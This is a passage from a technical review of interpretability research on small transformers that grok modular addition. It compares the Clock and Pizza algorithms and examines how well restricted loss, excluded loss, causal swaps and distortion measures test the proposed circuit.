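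Nanda and colleagues placed both divisions where the curves visibly bend, without a numerical rule. The bends are therefore not independent evidence that training has three phases. The order in which the curves move is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the boundaries are.

Other parts of the network also seem unfinished when excluded loss is already high. The weights become sparse mainly during cleanup, and the attention heads begin to treat the two inputs equally only around the time cleanup starts. A rise in excluded loss shows that the network relies on a frequency, but the circuit may still be unfinished.

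The logits can also show a clean pattern before the neurons do, because irregularities in individual neurons can cancel in the sum that produces the logits. A date based on the logits therefore applies to the combined output and may be too early for the steps that produce it.

### Choosing the frequencies with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies at the end of training, then applied them to the network at earlier points. Excluded loss had to rise at some point, because the finished network can't answer without these frequencies and a network that has only memorised hardly uses them. The timing and smoothness of the rise are the informative part of the result.

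A list of key frequencies taken from the finished network could also miss frequencies that the network used for a while and then dropped. One candidate is frequency 31, the sixth frequency in the mainline model's embedding. If the network's answers depended on it at epoch 5,000, removing only the final five frequencies would not reveal this.

The version of excluded loss that takes the highest value over all 56 frequencies doesn't need a list of key frequencies, so it also works on a network that is still training. Removing any one frequency from the lookup table raises the loss by only about a tenth, so a large rise is easy to recognise.

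The similarity between its curves and the original ones is the best available answer to the hindsight objection. But this version has two limitations:

- Its final value is much lower, at only about 0.02 in the finished mainline model instead of a value above chance.
- The highest loss may come from different frequencies at different checkpoints. A smooth curve could therefore hide a change in which frequencies the network uses.

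Excluded loss also uses information from outside the training set, because its waves are fitted to the logits of all pairs. Nanda and Lieberum suggest in a footnote that fitting to the training pairs alone would probably be enough.

The 2022 post describes an observation by Eric Michaud, who projected the untrained embedding onto the main directions of a trained network's embedding and found that the numbers already lay on a rough circle. Nanda and Lieberum see this as a hint that training strengthens directions that happened to start out well. The circle could also result from choosing the directions after training. Ruling this out would require comparing the circle with projections onto directions taken from other trained networks.

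### Separating two circuits without a list

Varma and colleagues avoided choosing frequencies by using all 56. For each checkpoint, they projected the logits onto the waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) at every frequency, and treated the result as the output of the generalising circuit and the remainder as the output of memorisation. They then compared how much each part contributed to the logit of the right answer.

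They picked one run at random, using a transformer of the same dimensions as the mainline model, also trained on addition modulo 113.

| Step | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 200 | Training accuracy was perfect and the weights were at their largest |
| 1,500 | The generalising part had overtaken the memorising part |
| 3,500 | Test loss began to fall |
| 6,000 | The network generalised well |

This supports the order in the three-phase account, since the generalising part was already ahead of the memorising part about 2,000 steps before test loss moved. The run also shows cleanup. After step 4,000, the memorising part contributed almost nothing to the right answer and the generalising part was shrinking, yet test loss kept falling. Varma and colleagues think the network was removing wrong answers that memorisation had produced on unseen pairs.

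Between steps 200 and 1,500, both parts grew while the weights shrank, which doesn't fit a simple handover from one part to the other. So the network was using its weights more efficiently for both kinds of solution at once, perhaps by dropping weights that served neither.

As Varma and colleagues warn, the projection overestimates the generalising circuit, because the waves also pick up some memorised answers. The lookup table from the previous section has no generalising circuit, yet the projection would attribute 5.5 of the right answer's 18.5 logit to one.

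That error alone is too small to explain the crossover at step 1,500. A pure lookup table would make the generalising part appear ahead only if the table held more than half of all pairs, and with a training set that large, the model would normally generalise with little or no delay. Still, the crossover probably came later than step 1,500 because of the overestimate.

They explain the changeover by efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit produces for a given size of weights. A general solution needs the same size of weights however many training pairs there are, while a memorised one needs larger weights as the training set grows. In the simulation with two tables, grokking appeared only when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When both tables learned at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed, and when the generalising table was less efficient,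 it never grew.

### Structure before the circuit is in use

Work from 2026 suggests that the circuit begins to form during the memorisation phase. Swaroop rebuilt networks from weights saved in that phase, and they got up to 85% of unseen pairs right. The test uses no information from later in training, because each neuron's frequency comes from the same checkpoint as the weights.

When Swaroop kept the wave heights and biases that the networks had at that stage, instead of making all the waves equally high, accuracy was between 37% and 63%. The waves were therefore arranged correctly before their heights and biases were right. The result held for several types of neuron, with the rebuilt networks reaching 79% to 100% accuracy. It did not hold for tanh neurons, but the rebuilding method also failed on fully trained tanh networks.

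In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, the transformer's eventual frequencies already stood out before it grokked, which supports the same conclusion. Those frequencies were again identified in hindsight, but the network's other frequencies provide a comparison.

He et al. trace the competition between frequencies to the random starting weights. The frequency that wins within a neuron tends to be the one that starts largest and with its phases closest to the right alignment. They also divide grokking into three stages, but theirs are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In their account, the frequencies are already competing during memorisation, so circuit formation has no clear starting point.

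*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the competition from the training data without assuming that Fourier waves matter. Adding a fixed a shifts every b by the same amount, wrapping around at the modulus. Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all such shifts, so when the weights are small, each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

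For one neuron and one frequency, let u, v and z be the strengths of the wave in the weights for a, for b and for the answer. When their phases are aligned, the equations reduce to

change in u = C·v·z − λu

and likewise for v and z, where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. If all three have the same strength x, the rate of change is x(Cx − λ). A wave weaker than λ/C dies out, while a stronger one grows at an accelerating rate. Wang and colleagues describe weight decay as a survival threshold for this reason. The acceleration can't continue for ever, because the approximation holds only while the weights are small.

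Their experiments fit this account. Most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew had one dominant frequency, and they grew as accuracy improved. But they trained on 80% of the pairs and gave random labels to a tenth of those, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without a delay when trained on at least 60% of the pairs. The equations help explain how a frequency gets selected, but the timing in these experiments can't be applied to the mainline model.

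These results change what circuit formation means more than where it falls in the sequence. A rise in excluded loss shows when the network's answers start to depend on waves that the network may have begun to arrange much earlier.

### When the phases repeat or reverse

Varma and colleagues also found runs that did not follow a single sequence of three phases. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, or 12% to 16% of the total. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, an outcome they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully.

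One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs. Its accuracy stayed there for another 10 million epochs, and then its weights suddenly shrank and test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network found a second, more efficient generalising circuit. If so, circuit formation and cleanup can happen more than once, and a list of frequencies from the finished network might include none of the first circuit's frequencies.

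Training can also reverse this process, which is called ungrokking. When networks that had learned to add were trained further on a small enough set of pairs, they returned to memorising and lost most of their test accuracy. The training set size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

The mainline run went through another, unexplained change around epoch 43,000, after its stable period, so Nanda and Lieberum analysed the network at epoch 40,000 although they trained it for 50,000. Training loss and trig loss fell, while test loss rose. The attention heads also began to attend to the equals sign, which they had not done before. A lower trig loss would normally suggest a better circuit, but here the network got worse on unseen pairs.

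### Why the measures do not predict the jump

The progress measures show changes in the network before test accuracy changes, but Nanda and colleagues say they can't use the measures to predict when grokking will happen. To do that, they would need to know how strong the circuit has to be before test loss drops, and they have no general theory of that threshold.

In the worked example, the threshold is the point where the generalising table's right answer begins to outweigh the memorising table's wrong one. It depends on how strongly memorisation favours wrong answers on unseen pairs. Neither loss measures this, because restricted loss discards most of the memorised output and excluded loss uses only training pairs. The five initialisations finished memorising at about the same time but grokked at different times, so the end of memorisation doesn't predict when grokking happens either.

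## Steps inside the network that the two losses cannot see

Restricted and excluded loss depend only on the logits, so two networks with identical logits get identical scores on both, even if their internal steps differ. The same is true of the curves over training, because each point comes from the logits of one checkpoint.

Some of the ablations by Nanda and colleagues act on the hidden neurons, but this adds little, because only the linear map W_L lies between those neurons and the logits. Deleting W_L's ten read-out directions from the activations has nearly the same effect as deleting the key waves in c from the logits.

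### What supports each step of the algorithm

The algorithm starts by placing the numbers on circles. Neither loss tests this step, and networks can add perfectly without it. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with various widths and attention settings, and only 34% of those that answered every held-out pair correctly had circular embeddings. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The evidence for circles in the mainline model comes from its embedding weights, which include one frequency that the network hardly uses.

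The next step is to multiply waves in a by waves in b. The losses don't test this either, but Nanda and colleagues examined the attention heads directly. In each head, the share of attention that goes to a is close to

0.5 + α·(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β·(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b))

for a single frequency k, a formula that explains 98% to 99% of the variation. Nearly all the remaining attention goes to b. Write the share for a as ½ + δ, and let V_a and V_b be the information that the head carries from the two positions. The head's output is then

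(½ + δ)·V_a + (½ − δ)·V_b = ½·(V_a + V_b) + δ·(V_a − V_b)

Because δ, V_a and V_b all consist of waves, the last term contains products of waves. Two of the four heads form products this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads have nearly opposite values of δ and carry nearly the same information, so their products cancel and they only make the waves larger. No head forms products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the neurons must form them.

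It is less clear how the neurons do this. The formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to most of the neurons include products of waves. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that such formulas describe the neurons' outputs without explaining how the neurons produce them.

In the third step, the network computes an internal value for the angle of a + b. Nanda and colleagues support this by showing that nearly all the variation along the read-out directions comes from waves in a + b. But W_L is linear, so the activity along the direction u_k is the strength of the wave cos(w_k c) in the logits. Any network with the same logits and the same kind of final layer would give the same result.

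The final step, which gives each answer c a score, has the most direct support, because the weights of W_L contain waves in c at five frequencies and almost nothing else.

| Step | What the two losses test | Other evidence from Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on circles | Nothing | Six frequencies in the embedding weights |
| Products of waves in a and b | Nothing | Fits to the attention and to the neurons' output |
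| Angle of a + b | Whether the logits contain it | Read-out directions, which largely repeat the logits |
| Score for each c | Whether the waves favour the right answer | Five frequencies in the weights of W_L |

The fits in the last column show that waves are present, but not that the answers depend on them. The losses can show that dependence. Three claims therefore rest on ablations: that the key frequencies are enough, that the network can't answer without them, and that it came to depend on them before test accuracy jumped. The claim that the network multiplies sines by cosines rests only on the fits.

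### A Pizza network passes both tests

The Pizza algorithm shows how much can change inside a network without affecting the two tests. Take 70 + 50 at frequency 14 again, where the two numbers sit almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint, which a Pizza network uses instead of adding the angles, is (−0.063, 0.028). In general, the midpoint is

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

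It contains half of the angle that the network needs, so the next step has to double it. Absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version that uses the midpoint's coordinates x and y:

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b))

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · sin(w_k(a+b))

For 70 + 50, the approximations are 0.035 and −0.040, while the expressions on the right are 0.047 and −0.051. Both approximations are about a quarter too small in magnitude, so together they still point in nearly the right direction, and 7 gets the highest score. But that score is tiny because the midpoint is close to the centre of the circle. For 60 + 60, which has the same answer, both numbers are at the same point on the circle, so the midpoint is there too and the score is large.

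Computing restricted loss removes this difference because the filter leaves only the Clock's waves, at 64% of their height, regardless of the distance between a and b.

The next table shows the score this gives to the right answer, 7, in an ideal Pizza network. The network uses the mainline model's five frequencies, and every wave has a height of 1.

| Logits | 60 + 60 | 70 + 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.00 | 2.59 |
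| Only the key frequencies | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Key frequencies removed | 1.82 | −0.59 |

If its waves were 11.6 high, this network would have a restricted loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, the same as that of the five cosines fitted to the mainline model.

An ideal Pizza network must pass both tests. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of averaged logits is never higher than the average of the separate losses. The filter averages the logits of pairs that share a sum, so it cannot raise the loss over all pairs. Once the key frequencies are removed, the logits of those pairs average zero for every answer. Logits of zero give the chance loss, ln 113, so the excluded loss must be at least that high. In the mainline model too, the loss fell when only the key frequencies were kept and rose above chance when they were removed.

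Accuracy after the removal would distinguish the two algorithms. An ideal Clock network would have nothing left in its logits, but the Pizza network would still give the correct answer, 7, the highest score for 60 + 60. It would tend to answer correctly when a and b are close together on most of its circles and incorrectly when they are far apart, a pattern that a single average loss hides.

### How to tell the two algorithms apart

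Variance explained separates the ideal algorithms better than either loss. The Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in ideal Pizza logits, compared with 95% for the mainline model. Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison on a trained network with constant attention, which gives a and b equal weight whatever their values. When they reduced its embedding to one circle at a time, the Clock formula explained 75% to 76% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula explained 99%.

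They also designed two measures that they could apply to many networks automatically:

- Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal Clock at one frequency, the similarity works out to cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.
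- Distance irrelevance concerns the logit of the right answer. It is the typical spread of this logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on a − b, as in the Pizza algorithm.

| Network (addition modulo 59) | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Standard attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

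The network with constant attention is close to an ideal Pizza. The other network is clearly different from a Pizza, but its gradient symmetry of 0.33 is also noticeably above the 0 of an ideal Clock. Distance irrelevance is harder to interpret for a Clock network. An ideal Clock gives the right answer the same logit for every pair, so both spreads are zero and the ratio is undefined. For a real Clock network, the measure therefore describes how the network departs from the ideal.

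Reducing the embedding to a few circles gave further evidence. With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Three circles raised its overall accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard network reached 100% with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two extremes, mixing constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with little learned attention tended towards the Pizza and those with more towards the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to become Clocks. The mainline model has standard attention and a width of 128, which would put it on the Clock side, though Zhong and colleagues used a smaller modulus and trained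 on 80% of the pairs. Standard attention also doesn't guarantee a Clock. After several tries with a width of 1,024, they found a network with standard attention that was a Pizza by both measures, with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

### Pizza networks with Clock logits

Variance explained is less reliable for trained networks than for ideal ones. Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers with constant attention, which should produce Pizzas, and analysed one in detail. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in that network's logits, and the Pizza formula only 86%.

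They traced this to a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

−cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

This helps most where the Pizza algorithm is weakest, which is when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. There, cos(w_k(a−b)) is −1, so the contribution favours the right answer. Zhong and colleagues had derived the same formula for what they call accompanying pizzas, but these had little effect on the answers in their trained network. They suspect weight decay had pruned them. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2, which may be why the extra waves mattered more in their network.

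A Fourier series shows why the correction makes the logits look like a Clock's:

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/(3π))·cos(w_k(a−b)) − smaller terms

The constant 2/π produces the Clock's waves, and the cosine term accounts for 18% of the variation in Pizza logits. The extra wave has the same form as the cosine term but the opposite sign. If the extra wave cancelled the cosine term completely, the Clock formula would explain 99% of the remaining variation and the Pizza formula 82%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured. At frequency 14, the factor for 70 + 50 would rise from 0.07 to 0.49, and the factor for 60 + 60 would fall from 1 to 0.58.

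Yip and colleagues checked whether the neurons still used the Pizza's method by splitting each neuron's output into two parts. These neurons output their input when it is positive and zero when it is negative, which equals half the input plus half its absolute value. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits produced by the absolute values alone, and the Clock formula explained 85%.

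The 95% figure for the mainline model therefore doesn't rule out a corrected Pizza. The sixth frequency in its embedding, 31, fits that possibility because it is equivalent to twice 41 (82 and 31 add up to 113, so they give the same cosine). This is weak evidence, since a sixth frequency chosen at random would be double one of the five key frequencies about one time in ten.

### Whether the two algorithms really differ

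McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and the sets have one number in common.

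A prime such as 113 has no useful factors, but a frequency can narrow down the answer much as a factor would. At frequency 14, the answers 7, 15 and 112 get almost the same score, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Other frequencies group the answers differently, and only the right answer is in the top-scoring group at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues also found that networks trained on addition modulo 66, which does have useful factors, tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

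This account unifies the algorithms at a high level, and McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry it out. Restricted and excluded loss also work at this level, since both test whether a few frequencies together pick out the answer.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about the circuits. It studies the inputs to the hidden neurons, just after the attention heads, where the Clock and Pizza algorithms should differ most. In a Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, the heads have already multiplied the embeddings of a and b, so the pairs (a, b) should lie on a circle, arranged by their sum, while in a Pizza the heads have only averaged the embeddings, so the pairs should fill a disc.

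Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to one group of its neurons, and the pairs (a, b) filled a disc, as in a Pizza network. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

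To check this on a larger scale, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59 and recorded which input pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs for networks with constant and standard attention were 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from the distribution for networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of mixing them first. The neurons in those networks use a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps a and b separate.

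Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results for gradient symmetry are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that the two attention designs are nearly the same. They recomputed the measure over every combination of a, b and c, instead of the random 100 that Zhong and colleagues used. The values for some constant-attention and standard-attention networks overlapped, so the measure can't classify every network. But the two groups were 0.78 apart on the same kind of scale, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table. They also found neurons in the standard-attention networks that received some products of waves along with the sums, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity.

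Much of the disagreement is about where the multiplication has to happen. A neuron that receives only a sum of waves can still produce products. The simplest case is a neuron that squares its input, which He and colleagues use in their theory. Write A, B and C for the angles of a, b and c, and φ for the neuron's phase. Squaring the sum gives

(cos(A+φ) + cos(B+φ))² = cos²(A+φ) + cos²(B+φ) + 2·cos(A+φ)·cos(B+φ)

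and the last term is a product. He and colleagues found that a neuron's output weights have twice the phase of its input weights, so the neuron adds this square to the logit of c with a weight proportional to cos(C+2φ). Averaged over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the total is

cos²((A−B)/2) · cos(A+B−C)

This is the Clock's wave multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b, much like the Pizza's output. Yip and colleagues derived the corresponding result for neurons that output zero when their input is negative. In their account, each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of an integral, and the exact integral equals the required wave. The approximation was off by 3% to 5% in the network they analysed.

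Zhong and colleagues' version of the Clock needs products before the neurons, so a disc at that point is evidence against it. Nanda and colleagues claimed more loosely that the attention heads and neurons form the products together, which is compatible with a disc. The mainline model is less clear. Two of its heads form products at frequencies 35 and 52, but the neurons have to form them at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where the model may work much like a Pizza. The networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained can't settle this, because they learned from 90% of the pairs with a weight decay of at most 0.0001, while the mainline model learned from 30% with a weight decay of 1.

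## Tests that reach the steps inside the network

Testing whether a network follows the proposed steps requires examining or changing values it computes before the logits. Several groups have done this, starting with Nanda and colleagues themselves.

### Replacing neurons with formulas

Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas, choosing only neurons for which the formula explained more than 85% of the variation. Each formula combines sines and cosines of w_k·a and w_k·b, and products of two of these, all at one frequency. The replacement raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy, so whatever the formulas miss in those neurons has little effect on the answers.

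The formulas take a and b as inputs, so the replacement bypasses the embedding and the attention heads. It also can't show whether the heads had already multiplied any waves. For example, a neuron might receive only the sum cos(w_k·a) + cos(w_k·b) and output zero when the sum is negative. By calculation, waves in a or b alone explain 74% of its variation, and products of a wave in a and a wave in b explain another 22%. This neuron would pass the 85% cutoff even though no earlier part of the network had multiplied any waves.

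In a stricter version of the test, Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of each activation that consists of cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%. That part accounts for only 11% of the variation in the example neuron, so the test can remove most of the variation in a neuron's activation. But like any test on the neurons' output, it is close to a test of the logits.

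Waves in a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variation along the read-out directions, but this finding has the same limitation. It shows that the angle of a + b is present at the neurons' output, but not whether it is present at any earlier point.

### Matching single steps and chains of steps

A description can fit every step of a network fairly well and still fail as a whole, because each step passes its errors on to the next. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) proposed four conditions, which they call axioms, covering both single steps and chains of steps.

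The conditions require two maps between the network and the algorithm. One turns the network's activations into the algorithm's values, such as the cosine of an angle, and the other turns those values back into activations.

| What has to agree | One step at a time | All steps from the input onwards |
|---|---|---|
| The internal values | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network's answer after replacement | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

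In the one-step tests, the algorithm starts from values translated from the network's activations. In the chained tests, it starts from a and b, and each later step uses the algorithm's own earlier results. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the 2023 paper's fits resemble evidence for component equivalence, and its ablations resemble evidence for component replaceability. These are the two one-step conditions. The paper has no evidence for the two chained conditions.

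Results for single steps put only a loose limit on the error that builds up over several steps. If the internal values disagree on at most 1% of inputs at each step, they disagree on at most 3% after three steps, but after 100 steps the limit is 100%, so it rules nothing out. For the replacement tests, even this limit holds only under extra assumptions, such as every step of the network being invertible.

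Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated the difference on another small transformer, which decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be true. They damaged the first step of their description by replacing 1% of the clauses with random ones. The one-step error rates for the two later steps stayed at 18.2% and 0.4%. The chained error rates for the internal values rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the second step and from 1.3% to about 3% at the third.

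### What the four conditions show for modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues divided the modular-addition transformer into three parts and compared each with a step of the algorithm. They compared the embedding with the algorithm's waves in a and b, the combined attention heads and hidden neurons with its waves in a + b, and the final weights with its choice of answer.

The reported ε of 0.000335 corresponds to a perfect match. It is above zero because it is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With no failures among the 8,939 pairs outside the training set, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/8,939).

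The significance of this result depends on what counts as a match. Cosines and sines are continuous, so a translated value will almost never equal the algorithm's value exactly. Unless the values are made discrete, ε is 1 for both equivalence conditions. For the embedding, Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to three decimal places. For the second part, they counted two sets of values as equal if the algorithm gives the same answer for both sets and the network does too.

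When they instead rounded the second part's values to one decimal place, ε was again 1. They acknowledge that the algorithm therefore doesn't fully capture the network's behaviour.

Rounding to one decimal is a strict test, however, because ten values have to match at once. Waves in a + b leave some variation along the read-out directions unexplained, equivalent to a typical error of 0.10 to 0.19 on a wave of height 1. Even random errors of 0.10 would leave the first decimal unchanged only 37% of the time, and all ten values would match for about one pair in 20,000. If the learned maps have errors of similar size, we should expect an ε of 1 from a network whose values are roughly right.

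The other criterion is too lenient. Any internal values that lead to the right answer satisfy it, so passing is weak evidence about the values themselves. A network using the Pizza algorithm would probably pass, since its waves have the correct angle and only their height varies.

The three-decimal match at the embedding is also weaker evidence than it looks. Palumbo and colleagues learned their linear translation maps from data. The embedding has 128 dimensions but represents only 113 numbers, so if the 113 embeddings are linearly independent, some linear map will send them to any chosen values. The random embeddings of an untrained network would therefore match the algorithm's cosines and sines just as well.

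The replacement test at the embedding is more informative. It translates the algorithm's 20 cosines and sines back into activations, so the rebuilt embeddings can contain only the five key frequencies. When the attention heads and neurons computed from these embeddings, the network still gave its usual answer on every test pair. Restricted loss can't show this, because it removes the other frequencies only after the network has finished its computation.

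Replacing the second part adds less new evidence, because it rebuilds the neurons' activations from waves in a + b, much as Nanda and colleagues did in their stricter neuron test. None of the four conditions tests where the network multiplies, because the attention heads and the neurons form a single part.

### Swapping an angle between two inputs

Deleting a value shows whether the network needs it. Replacing it with the value from a different input is a more specific test, because the algorithm then implies a particular change in the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but sets some internal values to what they would be on a source input.

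Suppose the base input has the sum s and the source input has the sum s′, and we swap only the angle at frequency 42. The Fourier multiplication algorithm predicts

logit of c = α₄₂·cos(w₄₂(s′−c)) + Σ α_k·cos(w_k(s−c))

where the sum runs over frequencies 14, 35, 41 and 52. The wave heights α_k are those of the mainline model, 8.9 for frequency 42 and between 5.6 and 8.5 for the others.

Take 70 + 50 as the base, with the answer 7, and 10 + 17 as the source, with the answer 27. The formula gives these logits:

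| Answer c | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (base answer) | 34.8 | 17.8 |
| 27 (source answer) | −9.9 | 7.2 |
| 46 | 10.4 | 27.5 |
| 81 | 10.4 | 27.3 |

The network should now answer 46, which is not the sum for either input. Without frequency 42, the answers 39 above and 39 below the correct one have the scores closest to it, and here the swapped wave raises both scores. This change would be good evidence that the network combines separate waves as the algorithm describes.

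Most swaps at frequency 42 have a less visible effect. By the same formula, the top answer stays at s for 64 of the 112 possible nonzero differences between s and s′, moves by 39 for 40 of them and moves by 33 for the other 8. It becomes s′ for only two of these differences, when s and s′ are 39 apart.

The top answer alone is a poor measure of success, because a hypothesis that the swap does nothing would predict it correctly 57% of the time. The logits for the answers 39 above and 39 below s are also always within 0.5 of each other, so noise could easily reverse their order. Comparing all 113 logits with the formula would be a better test.

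Swapping several frequencies together makes the top answer more informative. Frequencies 41, 42 and 52 have a combined height of 23.3, compared with 11.5 for the other two, so swapping all three usually favours s′ over s. Swapping all five should make the answer s′.

Geiger and colleagues also describe how to grade an imperfect match. The experimenter chooses a measure of similarity between the predicted and actual results, a distribution of swaps to try, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarize the scores. For this network, the similarity could be the share of variation in the logits after a swap that the formula explains.

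### Where to make the swap

Where the experimenter swaps the angle matters as much as which frequency they choose. Nanda and colleagues found the angle of a + b in the neurons' output, but swapping the wave there would almost automatically swap it in the logits too, even if the network had computed the wave in some other way.

Swapping part of the embedding would be a more demanding test. The experimenter could replace only the frequency-42 part of a's embedding with that of another number, a′. If the network uses the algorithm, the frequency-42 wave should move to a′ + b while the other four stay at a + b. Ordinary inputs don't test whether the network handles the frequencies separately, because all five angles come from the same pair of numbers. The swap could disturb the other waves through the attention heads or through the 79 neurons that respond to several frequencies.

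Internal values do not always line up with single neurons or known directions. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) gives a general formula for swapping part of an activation:

new activation = Q⁻¹·((1 − D)·Q·h_base + D·Q·h_source)

Q rotates the activations into new coordinates, D selects the coordinates to swap, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. Researchers usually train Q until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. In the mainline model, they could instead build Q from the known Fourier directions, which would reduce the risk that a flexible search finds a swap that works by accident.

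Searches found no published run of this test on a modular-addition transformer. The closest is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applies learned swaps to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on tasks with cyclic concepts such as months. One prompt asks for the month six months after October, and the other asks for the month two months after April. If the swap transfers only the number of months from the second prompt to the first, the model should answer December, two months after October. The measure of success is how often the model gives the predicted answer.

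That result cannot replace the missing test. Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on explicit addition modulo 7, 12 or 24, and the paper concludes that the model handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

Palumbo and colleagues point out that the usual score for a swap compares only outputs, so even a successful swap does not directly show that the network's internal values equal the algorithm's.

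### How far the network is from ideal multiplication

Fuentes and colleagues measured the shape of the computation between the embedding and the read-out directions. They started from the fact that multiplying complex numbers adds their angles. If the complex number z_a = cos(w_k·a) + i·sin(w_k·a) represents the position of a on the circle, and z_b represents the position of b, then the product z_a·z_b has the angle of a + b.

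Multiplication by a fixed complex number only rotates and resizes the plane, so a tiny circle around z_a stays a circle. A different computation may squash it into an ellipse. To measure this distortion, Fuentes and colleagues gave the trained network only the frequency-k parts of the two embeddings and calculated how the output would respond to small, continuous movements of z_a, including to points between or away from the 113 positions that actual inputs occupy.

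When the input moves by a small amount δ, the output changes by approximately αδ + βδ̄, where δ̄ is the mirror image of δ. The Beltrami coefficient, μ = β/α, measures the distortion. Its size |μ| is 0 for ideal multiplication. When |μ| is between 0 and 1, the map turns a small circle into an ellipse whose long axis is (1 + |μ|)/(1 − |μ|) times its short axis. When |μ| is above 1, the map also reflects the circle.

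| Frequency | Median distortion | Median axis ratio | Share of points flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.39 | 2.27 | 8.9% |
| 41 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 5.8% |
| 42 | 0.45 | 2.61 | 21.5% |
| 52 | 0.40 | 2.28 | 4.1% |

The network's map is therefore clearly different from complex multiplication at every key frequency. Measurements around 40 real input pairs gave similar medians, from 0.31 to 0.45. Fuentes and colleagues also trained six more networks and measured five frequencies in each. Of the 30 medians, 22 were between 0.30 and 0.45, but four were above 0.90.

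As Fuentes and colleagues note, this does not contradict the explanation by Nanda and colleagues. The network receives only 113 numbers, and it can add them correctly whatever it does with the points between them.

However, the values are close to what the Pizza algorithm would produce. That algorithm doubles the midpoint's angle without changing its distance from the centre. This stretches a tiny circle to twice its size in the direction around the centre and leaves its size in the outward direction unchanged. The resulting ellipse has an axis ratio of 2 everywhere, which is a distortion of exactly 1/3. This figure is calculated for the ideal algorithm and does not come from the paper.

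Frequencies 14 and 41 come closest to 1/3, and the attention heads form no products at either of them. At frequency 14, all the flipped points lie in a narrow band where a and b are opposite each other on the circle. There the midpoint reaches the centre and its angle is undefined. Both facts fit a network that works much like the Pizza algorithm at these frequencies. Frequency 42 fits less well because its distortion is the highest of the five, even though the heads form no products there either.

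A distortion of zero would not have shown that the network uses the Clock, because a network that squares the midpoint, computing (z_a + z_b)²/4, also turns tiny circles into circles wherever the midpoint is away from the centre. The measurement can therefore only provide evidence against ideal multiplication.

### Distortion, correct answers and training

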